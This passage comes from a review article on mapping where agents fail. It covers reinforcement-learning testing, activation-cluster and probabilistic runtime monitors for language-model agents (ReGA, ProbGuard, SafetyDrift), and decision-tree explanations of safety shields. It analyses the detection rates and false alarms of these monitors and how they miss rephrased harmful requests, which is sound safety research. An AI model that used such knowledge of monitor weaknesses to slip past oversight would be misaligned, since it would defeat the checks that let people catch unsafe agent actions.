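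Muškardin compared agents trained with two common algorithms, DQN and PPO, on ten clusters per task, with up to 8,000 runs per cluster. In Lunar Lander, the agents had almost the same average reward in ordinary runs, 280 and 283, but their failure rates differed significantly in eight of the ten clusters. In Cart Pole, both had a perfect score in ordinary runs, but their failure rates differed in six of the ten.

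The program repeats the test for a significant difference as the runs accumulate and stops at the first positive result, which makes a false positive much more likely than the nominal 5%. However, the PPO agent was worse in all eight Lunar Lander clusters, and the DQN agent was worse in all six Cart Pole clusters. If the differences were due to chance, they would probably have gone in both directions.

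It is less clear how much the failures matter in normal use. Muškardin confirmed that each agent also reaches the clusters by itself, but the steering policy may enter a cluster at a speed or angle that the agent never would. A failure after the handover may then come from a state that the agent avoids in its own runs, even though that state has the same cluster label as states the agent does reach.

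*Learning from the Test* describes a more recent method that also needs no model, only the states, actions and rewards a tester can observe while the agent runs. It assumes that the agent and the environment are deterministic, so the tester has no probabilities to estimate. In an environment with chance events, such as the insulin task with its irregular meals, a tester still has to estimate probabilities from repeated runs.

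## Language-model agents: safety scores for groups of states

A language-model agent receives a task in words, calls tools such as a file browser or email program, reads the results and decides on its next step. Its state includes all the text so far, the files and accounts it can reach and, if the tester can look inside the model, thousands of internal numbers. A tester can record runs, group the states and count how often each group leads to an unsafe outcome, but must first decide which states are alike.

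With texts, it isn't clear what to measure, because similar wording can differ in safety. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) turns "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread" by changing one word. It also points to harmless questions that contain an alarming word, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Waiting for the same state to come up twice doesn't work either. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reduces each step of 2,000 coding runs to a type of action, such as "search" or "edit", and still finds 1,730 different sequences.

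### ReGA: clusters of internal activations

While a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces several thousand numbers, called activations. Wei, Wu and Sun (2026), in *ReGA*, group texts by these numbers instead of by their words:

1. Collect 640 texts: 256 harmless requests, 256 harmless conversations, 64 harmful requests and 64 harmful conversations.
2. Record the activations in the model's middle layer at the end of each text, and reduce them to eight numbers with principal component analysis.
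3. Divide the texts into 32 clusters with k-means.
4. Give each cluster a score, which is the share of its texts that are harmless.

To judge a new text, the program follows the activations from cluster to cluster as the model reads. It adds the cluster scores of the last few steps to the frequencies with which harmless texts make the same moves, and judges the text harmful if the total is below a threshold. In one example, a request for code that exploits software flaws spent three steps in a cluster with a score of 0.92 and then two in a cluster with a score of 0.12, for a sum of 3.0. The moves between these steps added 1.8, bringing the total to 4.8, below the threshold of 5.34. A request for health tips reached 6.5.

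A score of 0.92 is less reassuring than it looks, because the collection contains four harmless texts for every harmful one. A cluster unrelated to harm would score 0.8. If the collection had equal numbers of harmless and harmful texts, the 0.92 cluster would score only about 0.74. The scores can rank clusters, but they do not give the probability that a request in everyday use is harmless.

Wei and colleagues tested ReGA on six open models with about 7 billion parameters each. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random harmless text scores higher than a random harmful one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On new texts from the same two sources, AUROC averaged 0.975 for requests and 0.985 for conversations. On texts from other sources, ReGA recognised 87% of the harmful ones and accepted 97% of the ordinary ones. With Koala, one of the six models, it recognised only 53% of the harmful ones.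 ReGA recognised 76% of requests on inappropriate topics, but only 36% of requests for advice that a model may not be qualified to give.

These scores describe the model's input more than its behavior. Refusing a harmful request is safe behavior, but the request still falls into a low-scoring cluster. Mapping an agent's actions, such as deleting files, would require recordings labeled with what the agent did.

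The clusters are also hard to interpret. Wei and colleagues concede that people may not be able to read a meaning from them directly, and k-means produces 32 clusters whether or not the activations form natural groups. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), an algorithm that looks for dense groups left 77.1% of an agent's sentences outside every group. The paper used k-means for its main analysis, partly because it assigns every sentence to a cluster, and described the clusters in words only afterwards. If ReGA's activations are spread out in the same way, the borders between its clusters are partly arbitrary. This seems to do little harm to overall accuracy, since repeating k-means from five starting points hardly changed the AUROC.

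### ProbGuard: groups that an expert describes

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard* (a different Wang), let an expert define the groups through statements that are either true or false in every state. Their example is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for ten minutes or more while the stove is on. It needs three statements:

- The stove is on.
- The agent is in the kitchen.
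- The agent has been away for at least ten minutes.

Three true-or-false statements give at most eight groups, and anyone can understand what each group means. The program counts the moves between groups in recorded runs. For example, 31 of 184 moves (about 17%) from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to "stove on". A model checker then calculates the probability of staying safe from each group, and the program intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold.

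A move that never occurs in the recordings would normally get a probability of zero. ProbGuard avoids this by adding one imaginary observation for every move that the expert considers possible:

- estimated probability of moving from *c* to *c*′ = (recorded moves from *c* to *c*′ + 1) / (all recorded moves from *c* + number of possible next groups)

Suppose a group has two possible next groups, one of them unsafe. If the recordings contain only two moves from it, both harmless, the estimated risk is 25%. With 200 harmless moves, it is about 0.5%. A rarely visited group can therefore get a poor score only because data are missing. This causes false alarms, but it is safer than assuming that unseen moves can't happen.

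Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the method on a GPT-4o-mini agent in a simulated household, with 30 recorded runs per task. When the estimated probability of staying safe fell below the threshold, the program either stopped the agent or warned it and let it choose again.

| | Runs that broke a safety rule | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
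| Stop below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Without monitoring, the two shares add up to 100%, so apparently every run either broke a rule or completed its task. If so, stopping runs below 0.9 prevented nearly all the unsafe runs but also ended about five in six of those that would have finished safely.

ProbGuard learns from runs of the task it will monitor, so these results concern new runs of familiar tasks. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 recordings for the household tasks, but calculated that they would need between 530 and about 100,000 to be 95% sure that an estimate is wrong by at most ten percentage points. They measured false alarms only for Apollo, a self-driving system that is not a language model. On safe drives, ProbGuard raised false alarms in no cases at a threshold of 0.3, in 75% of cases at 0.5 and in all cases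 at 0.7.

The expert's statements probably account for much of the method's success. Cho and colleagues applied ProbGuard to five collections of runs that had no such statements, grouping states by the agent's latest action. Even with the best of 20 settings, its AUROC for predicting failure was only 0.53 to 0.72. Their own method, which also uses details such as message lengths and error rates, reached 0.70 to 0.94. Cho and colleagues were testing a rival method, and they mostly measured task failures rather than safety violations, but their results suggest that ProbGuard won't work well without someone who knows what is dangerous in the task at hand. *ATLAS* (2026) describes ways to reduce the expert's work, such as using decision trees to find the statements or a language model to label the agent's steps.

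### SafetyDrift: five risk levels

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) uses the same groups for every task. It describes a state by the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules sort the resulting 60 combinations into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. For example, an agent that has only read customers' personal details is at "mild". If it then sends an email, it moves to "violated", because nobody can take the email back.

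An agent based on Claude Sonnet worked through 40 simulated office and programming tasks, most of them several times, which produced 357 runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori used 285 of these for training. They contain 2,375 transitions, from which the researchers estimated the probability of each move:

| From | To safe | To mild | To elevated | To critical | To violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
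| Mild | 0 | 0.74 | 0.13 | below 0.005 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

The chance that an agent at "safe" moves to "mild" and then straight to "violated" is 0.32 × 0.13, or about 4%. The only other two-step path to a violation, through "elevated", adds 0.14 × 0.07, or about 1%.

Over an unlimited number of steps, the model predicts a violation with certainty from every level. This is because it has no state for a finished task, so the agent carries on until something goes wrong. The real runs lasted about eight steps on average, and Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore look only a few steps ahead. Within five steps, the probability of a violation is 46% from "mild" but only 30% from "critical". The order is reversed because "mild" states occur mostly in tasks where violations are common:

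| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Debugging code | 67 | 2 |

They therefore estimated separate probabilities for each type of task. An alarm based on these probabilities caught 36 of 38 violations in the 72 runs they had held back, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms in 4 of 34 safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 20 violations and raised 13 false alarms.

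However, a simpler rule might have done equally well: raise the alarm at the start of every communication or data-handling task, whatever the agent does. Across all 357 runs, this rule would catch 180 of 186 violations and raise false alarms in 20 of 171 safe runs. If the 72 test runs have the same proportions, as the researchers intended, it would catch 36 of 38 violations with 4 false alarms, which matches the reported result. Dhodapkar and Pishori don't report this comparison. Without it, the test provides no evidence that the risk levels detect more than the type of task does, although the levels may help to decide when to step in.

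The violation rates may also be too high. Dhodapkar and Pishori point out that their labels depend on which tools the agent used, not on how it used them. An agent that removes all personal details before emailing a summary still counts as having leaked data. If a task requires reading customer records and emailing a report, no agent can complete it without a recorded violation.

### What a group that is 95% safe can hide

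ReGA's score is a proportion, and the other two methods calculate their probabilities from proportions, but in Skiing a whole cluster was labelled unsafe after one failed test. The difference matters most for groups that are mostly safe, such as a group of 100 states of which five are unsafe.

If a tester finds one of the five failing states, the one-failure rule wrongly marks the other 95 as unsafe. The label also doesn't show how common failures are, since a group in which every state fails would get the same label. A sample of 20 misses all five 32% of the time, and the label then doesn't show that the group has any failures.

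A score of 0.95 shows that failures exist and are uncommon, but not where they are. With a threshold of 0.9, the group passes, so all five unsafe states are wrongly judged safe. The score would also be 0.95 if every state in the group had a 5% chance of an accident, but then the agent would need to become more reliable throughout the group. If five states always fail, the tester should find out what they have in common and split the group.

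A proportion also doesn't show how many texts it is based on. ReGA's clusters contain 20 texts on average, so a score of 0.95 may mean 19 harmless texts out of 20. The true share could then plausibly be from 76% to 99%. For 950 out of 1,000, the range would be 94% to 96%.

High scores can also be misleading when an agent takes many steps. If an agent passes through ten groups and has an independent 95% chance of getting through each one safely, its chance of completing the run without an accident is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. ProbGuard and SafetyDrift account for this by calculating risk over several steps.

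A tester can avoid choosing between the two rules by reporting "19 of 20 passed" and identifying the one failing state. This preserves the proportion, the amount of evidence and the location of the known failure.

### Does the label include enough history?

ProbGuard and SafetyDrift both assume that a tester can predict what happens next from the current group alone. In ProbGuard's stove example, an agent that left the kitchen one minute ago is in the same group as one that left nine minutes ago, since neither has been away for ten. The program therefore gives both the same probability of staying safe, although the second has far less time to get back. An expert could fix this by adding a statement such as "the agent has been away for at least five minutes". Wang, Poskitt and colleagues warn that their statistical guarantee covers errors from small samples but not from missing statements.

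The risk level in SafetyDrift does not account for the type of task. From "mild", the overall probability of a violation within five steps is 46%, which does not match any of the four task categories. The probability is about 85% in communication tasks, between 56% and 67% in data handling, and below 5% in the two technical categories.

Earlier risk levels also help predict the next one. Dhodapkar and Pishori predicted it correctly 75.3% of the time from the current level, 81.6% from the last two and 83.6% from the last three. A statistical test also rejected the assumption that the current level is enough. They still kept the model that uses only the current level, because using the last two didn't change the number of detected violations or false alarms. But if the type of task decides nearly every alarm, extra history could hardly have changed those numbers.

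*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) makes such checks a routine part of building a model from an agent's runs. Its program clusters the agent's steps, tests whether knowing the previous group as well as the current one improves predictions enough to justify a more complicated model, and compares the predicted time to success with the times in runs it did not use to build the model. If either check fails, the tester should divide the data, for example by type of task, before counting. The method did well on artificial runs, but its developers have not yet tried it on the detailed records of common agent benchmarks.

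A state can also include the entire history. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026), it contains the user's request, everything the agent has observed so far and the safety costs it has accumulated. This preserves all the relevant information but makes almost every state unique, so a tester can't estimate a state's risk by counting outcomes from earlier visits to it.

### New tasks and new models

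The frequencies also have to hold for tasks that differ from the recorded ones. SafetyDrift's test can't show whether they do. Dhodapkar and Pishori divided the runs at random within each category, so most of the 72 test runs were probably of tasks that also appeared in training. A stricter test would exclude all runs of some tasks, or an entire category, from training.

Wang, Wei and colleagues, including ReGA's first author, trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless requests by a model's internal activations. The classifiers were right more than 98% of the time on familiar sources, but recognised only 0% to 31% of the harmful requests in a collection from another source. They had mainly learned typical phrasings and alarming words. When the researchers made harmful requests harmless but kept their sentence structure, the classifiers still judged 63% to 92% of them harmful.

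These were ordinary classifiers rather than ReGA's clusters, and ReGA recognised 81% of the harmful requests in the same collection. But its training requests came from a different source and may have been closer in style to the test requests. Wei and colleagues show one harmless request with a suspicious phrase, about singing a song "without drawing attention", which ReGA correctly accepted. One example cannot rule out that ReGA also relies on phrasing. Running ReGA on the rewritten harmless requests would test this directly.

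If the agent's model changes, the tester has to rebuild ReGA's clusters, because they consist of one network's activations and have no meaning in another network. ProbGuard's statements and SafetyDrift's risk levels still apply, but the new model may move between the groups they define with different frequencies.

Dhodapkar and Pishori repeated some of their tasks with Claude Haiku, a smaller model from the same company. The probability of moving from "mild" to "violated" was 11.6% for Haiku and 11.9% for Sonnet on the same tasks. But they had only 19 runs with Haiku, so the close match may be a coincidence.

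Cho and colleagues had far more data, with thousands of customer-service runs by four models from two companies. A single graph of possible steps fitted all four models, probably because they had the same tools and instructions, but the frequencies of the steps differed. A failure predictor trained on one model had an average AUROC of 0.877 when tested on the same model and 0.786 when tested on a different one, and for the worst pairs it was not much better than guessing. When the model changes, a tester can therefore often keep the groups, but should record new runs and recount the transitions.

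## Decision trees: stating in words where danger lies

ProbGuard's groups are easy to understand because an expert described them in words before the program counted anything. Most of the other maps consist of coordinates, boxes or clusters without a description, so an engineer who wants to repair the agent has to work out what the failing states have in common. A decision tree can supply the description. It sorts states by yes-or-no questions, such as "is the hole less than two tiles away?", and a reader can turn the answers that lead to a label into a sentence.

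### What makes a region readable

People can read the gridworld map at a glance because its cells and triangles show every variable. A skier's state has four variables and a flat drawing shows two of them, so a complete Skiing map takes 48 drawings, one for each combination of eight tilts and six speeds. Each drawing covers about 46,000 positions. A reader has to compare drawings to find out whether the agent fails more often at high speed. Pranger and colleagues write that the unsafe regions offer "interpretable insights" into a policy's weaknesses, but they did not test this with readers.

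A single sentence, such as "the skier is too close to a tree to turn at this speed", could cover all 48 drawings and could also apply to a different slope. But it uses the distance to the nearest tree, which is not one of the four variables, so someone has to think of adding that variable.

### Four categories of risk

In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) learn trees that describe danger in this way, to explain the decisions of a shield that blocks risky actions. (Pranger is a co-author, and this Chakraborty is not the author of the runway studies.) Such a shield is usually a long table that lists the permitted actions in each state without reasons.

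Like importance-driven testing, their method needs an MDP and a safety property. It calculates two kinds of risk over the next *h* steps, where *h* may be infinite:

- risk of a state: risk(*s*, *h*) = the lowest probability of an accident that any policy can achieve from *s*
- risk of an action: risk(*s*, *a*, *h*) = Σ P(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × risk(*s*′, *h* − 1)

The user chooses the highest acceptable risk, ε. An action is safe if its risk is at most ε, and each state then falls into one of four categories:

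- **Safe:** every action is safe.
- **Critical:** some actions are safe and others are not.
- **Dangerous:** no action is safe, but no accident has happened yet.
- **Unsafe:** the agent has already violated the safety property.

If the threshold δ is 1 − ε, the dangerous states are the doomed states in which the accident has not yet happened. Every critical state has a positive importance rank because its actions differ in risk.

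### From the category to the consequences

Rieder and colleagues use three trees, which answer increasingly specific questions. In their example, a car is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and a human operator asks why the car isn't allowed to keep its speed.

1. The category tree classifies the state as critical, because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away.
2. The action tree lists braking as the only safe action, because the obstacle is less than 5 metres away. At a greater distance, keeping the speed would also be safe.
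3. The consequence tree traces what follows if the car keeps its speed. It reaches position 5, and from there even braking leads to a collision within two steps.

The program learns a separate action tree for each critical or dangerous leaf of the category tree. In a dangerous leaf, where no action is safe, the action tree gives the least risky action.

To build the consequence tree, the program assumes that the agent takes the blocked action once and then always acts as safely as possible. If outcomes depend on chance, it collects the most probable paths to an accident until their total probability exceeds ε. In Frozen Lake, with ε set to 0.075, the paths it collected for a step north from one tile had a total probability of 0.08.

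### How large the trees are

Rieder and colleagues tested the method on random Frozen Lake grids of up to 50 × 50 tiles, on a simulated motorway and on a simple model of a taxiing aircraft. On the motorway, the car had to stay at least 20 metres from other vehicles, with no risk allowed. The table compares the number of states in the shield with the number of nodes in the trees, where a node is a question or a final label.

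| | States in the shield | One tree for the whole shield | Category tree | Action tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing on slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

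(For three lanes with variable speed, their appendix gives slightly different sizes: just under 70 nodes for the category tree and 36 for the average action tree.)

The shield has about 34 to 4,000 times as many states as the category tree has nodes, yet the tree classifies every state in the model correctly. Some action trees are much larger than the average. With two lanes and variable speed, for example, one has 81 nodes and the others are small.

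Splitting the explanation into levels doesn't necessarily make it shorter. A category tree with 57 nodes has 29 leaves. If 12 or more of them need an action tree of average size, the trees together have more nodes than the single tree with 555. Splitting helps someone who asks about one state, because they have to follow only one path through each tree. An engineer who wants to know everywhere the car is in danger still has to read the whole category tree.

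### A dangerous situation is not an agent's mistake

The categories depend only on the model and on ε, so a well-trained agent and a badly trained one get the same tree. In the earlier two-state example, a threshold of 0.85 corresponds to an ε of 0.15. Going right in s1 has a risk of 0 and going left has a risk of 0.1, so s1 is in the "safe" category. In s2, going forward has a risk of 0.1 and sidestepping has a risk of 0.5, so s2 is critical. But an agent that goes left and then sidesteps has a 0.5 chance of an accident from s1, so s1 is a failure state for that agent even though its category is "safe".

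The category also assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible after the next action. If it instead takes a new risk at every step, the risks add up over a run, as they do for language-model agents, even though each action is within the limit. When ε is 0, as on the motorway, permitted actions can't add up to a risk this way.

Rieder and colleagues do not use their trees to describe an agent's errors. Their method could probably be adapted to do so, because importance-driven testing already supplies the necessary labels. The following procedure is an inference from the two papers, and neither paper tests it:

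1. Use importance-driven testing to label every state as safe, doomed or an avoidable failure.
2. Learn a tree that predicts these labels from meaningful quantities, such as the distance to the nearest hazard.
3. For each leaf that contains avoidable failures, compare the agent's actions with those that the shield would permit.

In the gridworld, such a leaf might be "the agent faces the lava from a slippery tile", with a note that the agent moves forward there. An engineer could then add training runs that start in this situation. Doomed states, where no agent could be safe, need their own label, because otherwise much of the tree could describe them.

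Rare failures are hard for a decision tree to learn. At a noise level of 0.75, the drone had 15 avoidable failure states out of 25,517, so a tree that predicted no avoidable failures would be 99.94% accurate. The engineer would have to give those 15 states extra weight or let the tree grow until it made no mistakes. In Skiing, it would be better to train the tree only on states where the agent actually ran, because a tree that also learned from implied verdicts would partly describe the outlines of the clusters.

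Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already learned trees from an agent's failures, but those trees classified whole runs instead of single states. The researchers grouped states by the values the agent assigned to its actions, and recorded which groups each run passed through. In Cart Pole, where a failure meant the cart left its track, the median tree caught 98.9% of the failed runs, and 98.75% of the runs it flagged had failed. In Mountain Car, the figures were 93% and 96.25%.

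These results come from equal numbers of failed and successful runs. If an agent failed only once in a hundred runs and the Cart Pole tree made errors at the same rates, fewer than half of the runs the tree flagged would be real failures.

The rules also had to be interpreted, because they identify groups of states only by number. Under one rule, a run fails if it passes through groups 12 and 23 but never through group 5. To find out what this meant, Zolfagharian and colleagues compared the typical positions, speeds and angles of the states in each group. In groups 12 and 23, the cart is close to the right border and the pole leans strongly to the right. In the researchers' view, the agent then has no choice but to push the cart over the border. The rule therefore describes the end of a failed run, and the mistake that led to it probably happened earlier.

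### Good questions make small trees

The size of a tree depends heavily on its predicates, the quantities it can ask about. Suppose the delivery robot is heading for the hole and can brake but not swerve. It moves at speed 1, 2, 3 or 4 and is between 1 and 10 tiles away, which gives 40 states. It needs *v*²/2 tiles to stop, so 12 of the states are doomed. If a tree can ask only about speed or distance, it has to approximate the curve in steps:

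| Tree | Nodes | False safe verdicts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, using speed and distance | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Doomed if speed is at least 3 and distance at most 7 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Doomed if speed is at least 2 and distance at most 7 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Exact, using distance minus stopping distance | 3 | 0 | 0 |

An algorithm that counts both kinds of error equally would select the second tree over the third, because it makes four mistakes instead of nine. The third may be better for a safety map, since it never labels a doomed state safe. The last tree is exact and the smallest, but whoever writes its predicate must already know the formula for the stopping distance.

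Rieder and colleagues supplied predicates of this kind for the motorway. One is how much distance the car would have left before breaking the 20-metre rule if it accelerated. Still, the tree for three lanes and variable speed is large, because it has to cover special cases, such as a car that can escape by moving to the right-hand lane and then braking or changing back. A further predicate for these cases would make the tree much smaller, but writing it requires detailed knowledge of the problem. Rieder and colleagues want to automate the search for predicates.

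Tree size also depends on the shape of the dangerous region. When holes covered about 4% of the Frozen Lake grids, the trees stayed small even on large grids. At 20%, they grew, because a tile surrounded by several holes may be dangerous instead of critical, and separating the two takes more questions.

A decision tree can completely miss the cause of a failure if it lacks the relevant predicate. The taxiing tree tests only the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, so it could not describe a failure caused by a misleading runway marking.

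Pruning a decision tree makes it easier to read, but the share of states it gets right is a poor measure of how much harm the pruning does. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) trained simple models to copy the decisions of learned agents. For one Lunar Lander agent, a decision tree chose the same action in 78% of states but earned only 45.6% of the agent's reward. Another simple model agreed with the agent in only 73% of states, yet earned almost twice the agent's reward. A simplified tree may therefore make few but serious mistakes, and a tester should check for them separately in critical states.

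A tree that fits the model perfectly can also be wrong about the real environment. In the motorway version with three lanes and variable speed, agents crashed a few times during training even with the shield. Rieder and colleagues attribute these crashes to inaccuracies in the model.

### What readers can do with rules and trees

Rieder and colleagues measure how understandable a tree is by counting its nodes. They did not show their trees to users, and suggest a user study as future work. Such studies seem to be rare. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers that described rules in formal logic as interpretable, and found that none had tested that claim on people.

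In their own test, they showed 62 people the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, along with rules for the agent's movements. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would keep the agent away from its opponents and win the game. The rules appeared as a formula, as indented text or as a decision tree.

With three possible answers, people were right 45% of the time on average. The format did not significantly affect accuracy, although participants preferred text. They were usually right when the rules were sound but usually wrong when the rules allowed the agent to lose, in effect calling unsafe rules safe. Participants who knew formal logic did somewhat better, but were just as confident when they were wrong. Siu told MIT News that the rule sets were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

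Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also called *STL*, tested whether drawing example routes before answering would help people. The 55 participants chose between two possible answers and were right 65% of the time on average. Drawing routes made no significant difference, even when the program showed people whether their routes obeyed the rules.

Reading a risk tree should be easier than these tasks, because each leaf already has a verdict, while the participants had to work out what the rules allowed. The results are therefore only weak evidence against risk trees, but they are a good reason not to assume that people understand a rule just because it is short and precise.

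Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to work out which action a decision tree would choose in the game Ms. Pac-Man. The tree's questions were about unnamed features, such as whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, so a person could answer by comparing numbers without understanding the agent. The study also scored answers against the tree's choice rather than the original agent's, and did not ask about failures. In the user study of *CAPS*, people also identified an agent's next action, not its failures.

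The best evidence that descriptions of weak spots help people comes from work on classifiers. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) asked 225 people to identify fake reviews, satellite images or birds. Some worked alone, some had help from an AI system, and some had that help and were told how accurate the system was on types of item where it did badly. These descriptions could help people correct the system's errors and make them rely on it more for other items. The benefit depended on how obvious the errors were and on whether people could find the right answer themselves.

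This supports short descriptions in words, but the participants had an easier task than the reader of a tree. Each description appeared next to the items it applied to, so participants didn't have to work out whether a new case fell inside the weak region. Cabrera and colleagues also cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that people work best with AI systems whose errors follow a simple, predictable pattern. If so, an agent with jagged failure regions may remain hard to work with even when the map is accurate.

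Maps may also help developers form ideas about what is wrong. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021), eight of the ten developers who used a tool based their hypotheses about systematic errors on its map, which placed related failure reports near each other. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) describes summaries of a driving agent's behaviour meant to help a person decide when to take over. The first results were promising but mixed.

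None of these studies had people use a map of safe and unsafe states, or a risk tree, to predict an agent's failures or repair the agent. The researchers who retrained TaxiNet on its runway failures did use a map to repair it, but a program could have selected the images without anyone reading the map. To test this directly, researchers could give some engineers a tree and others a drawing or a list of failures, then ask them all to predict what the agent will do from new starting states. They should count missed failures separately from false alarms, because participants in the capture-the-flag study tended to overlook cases where the agent could lose.
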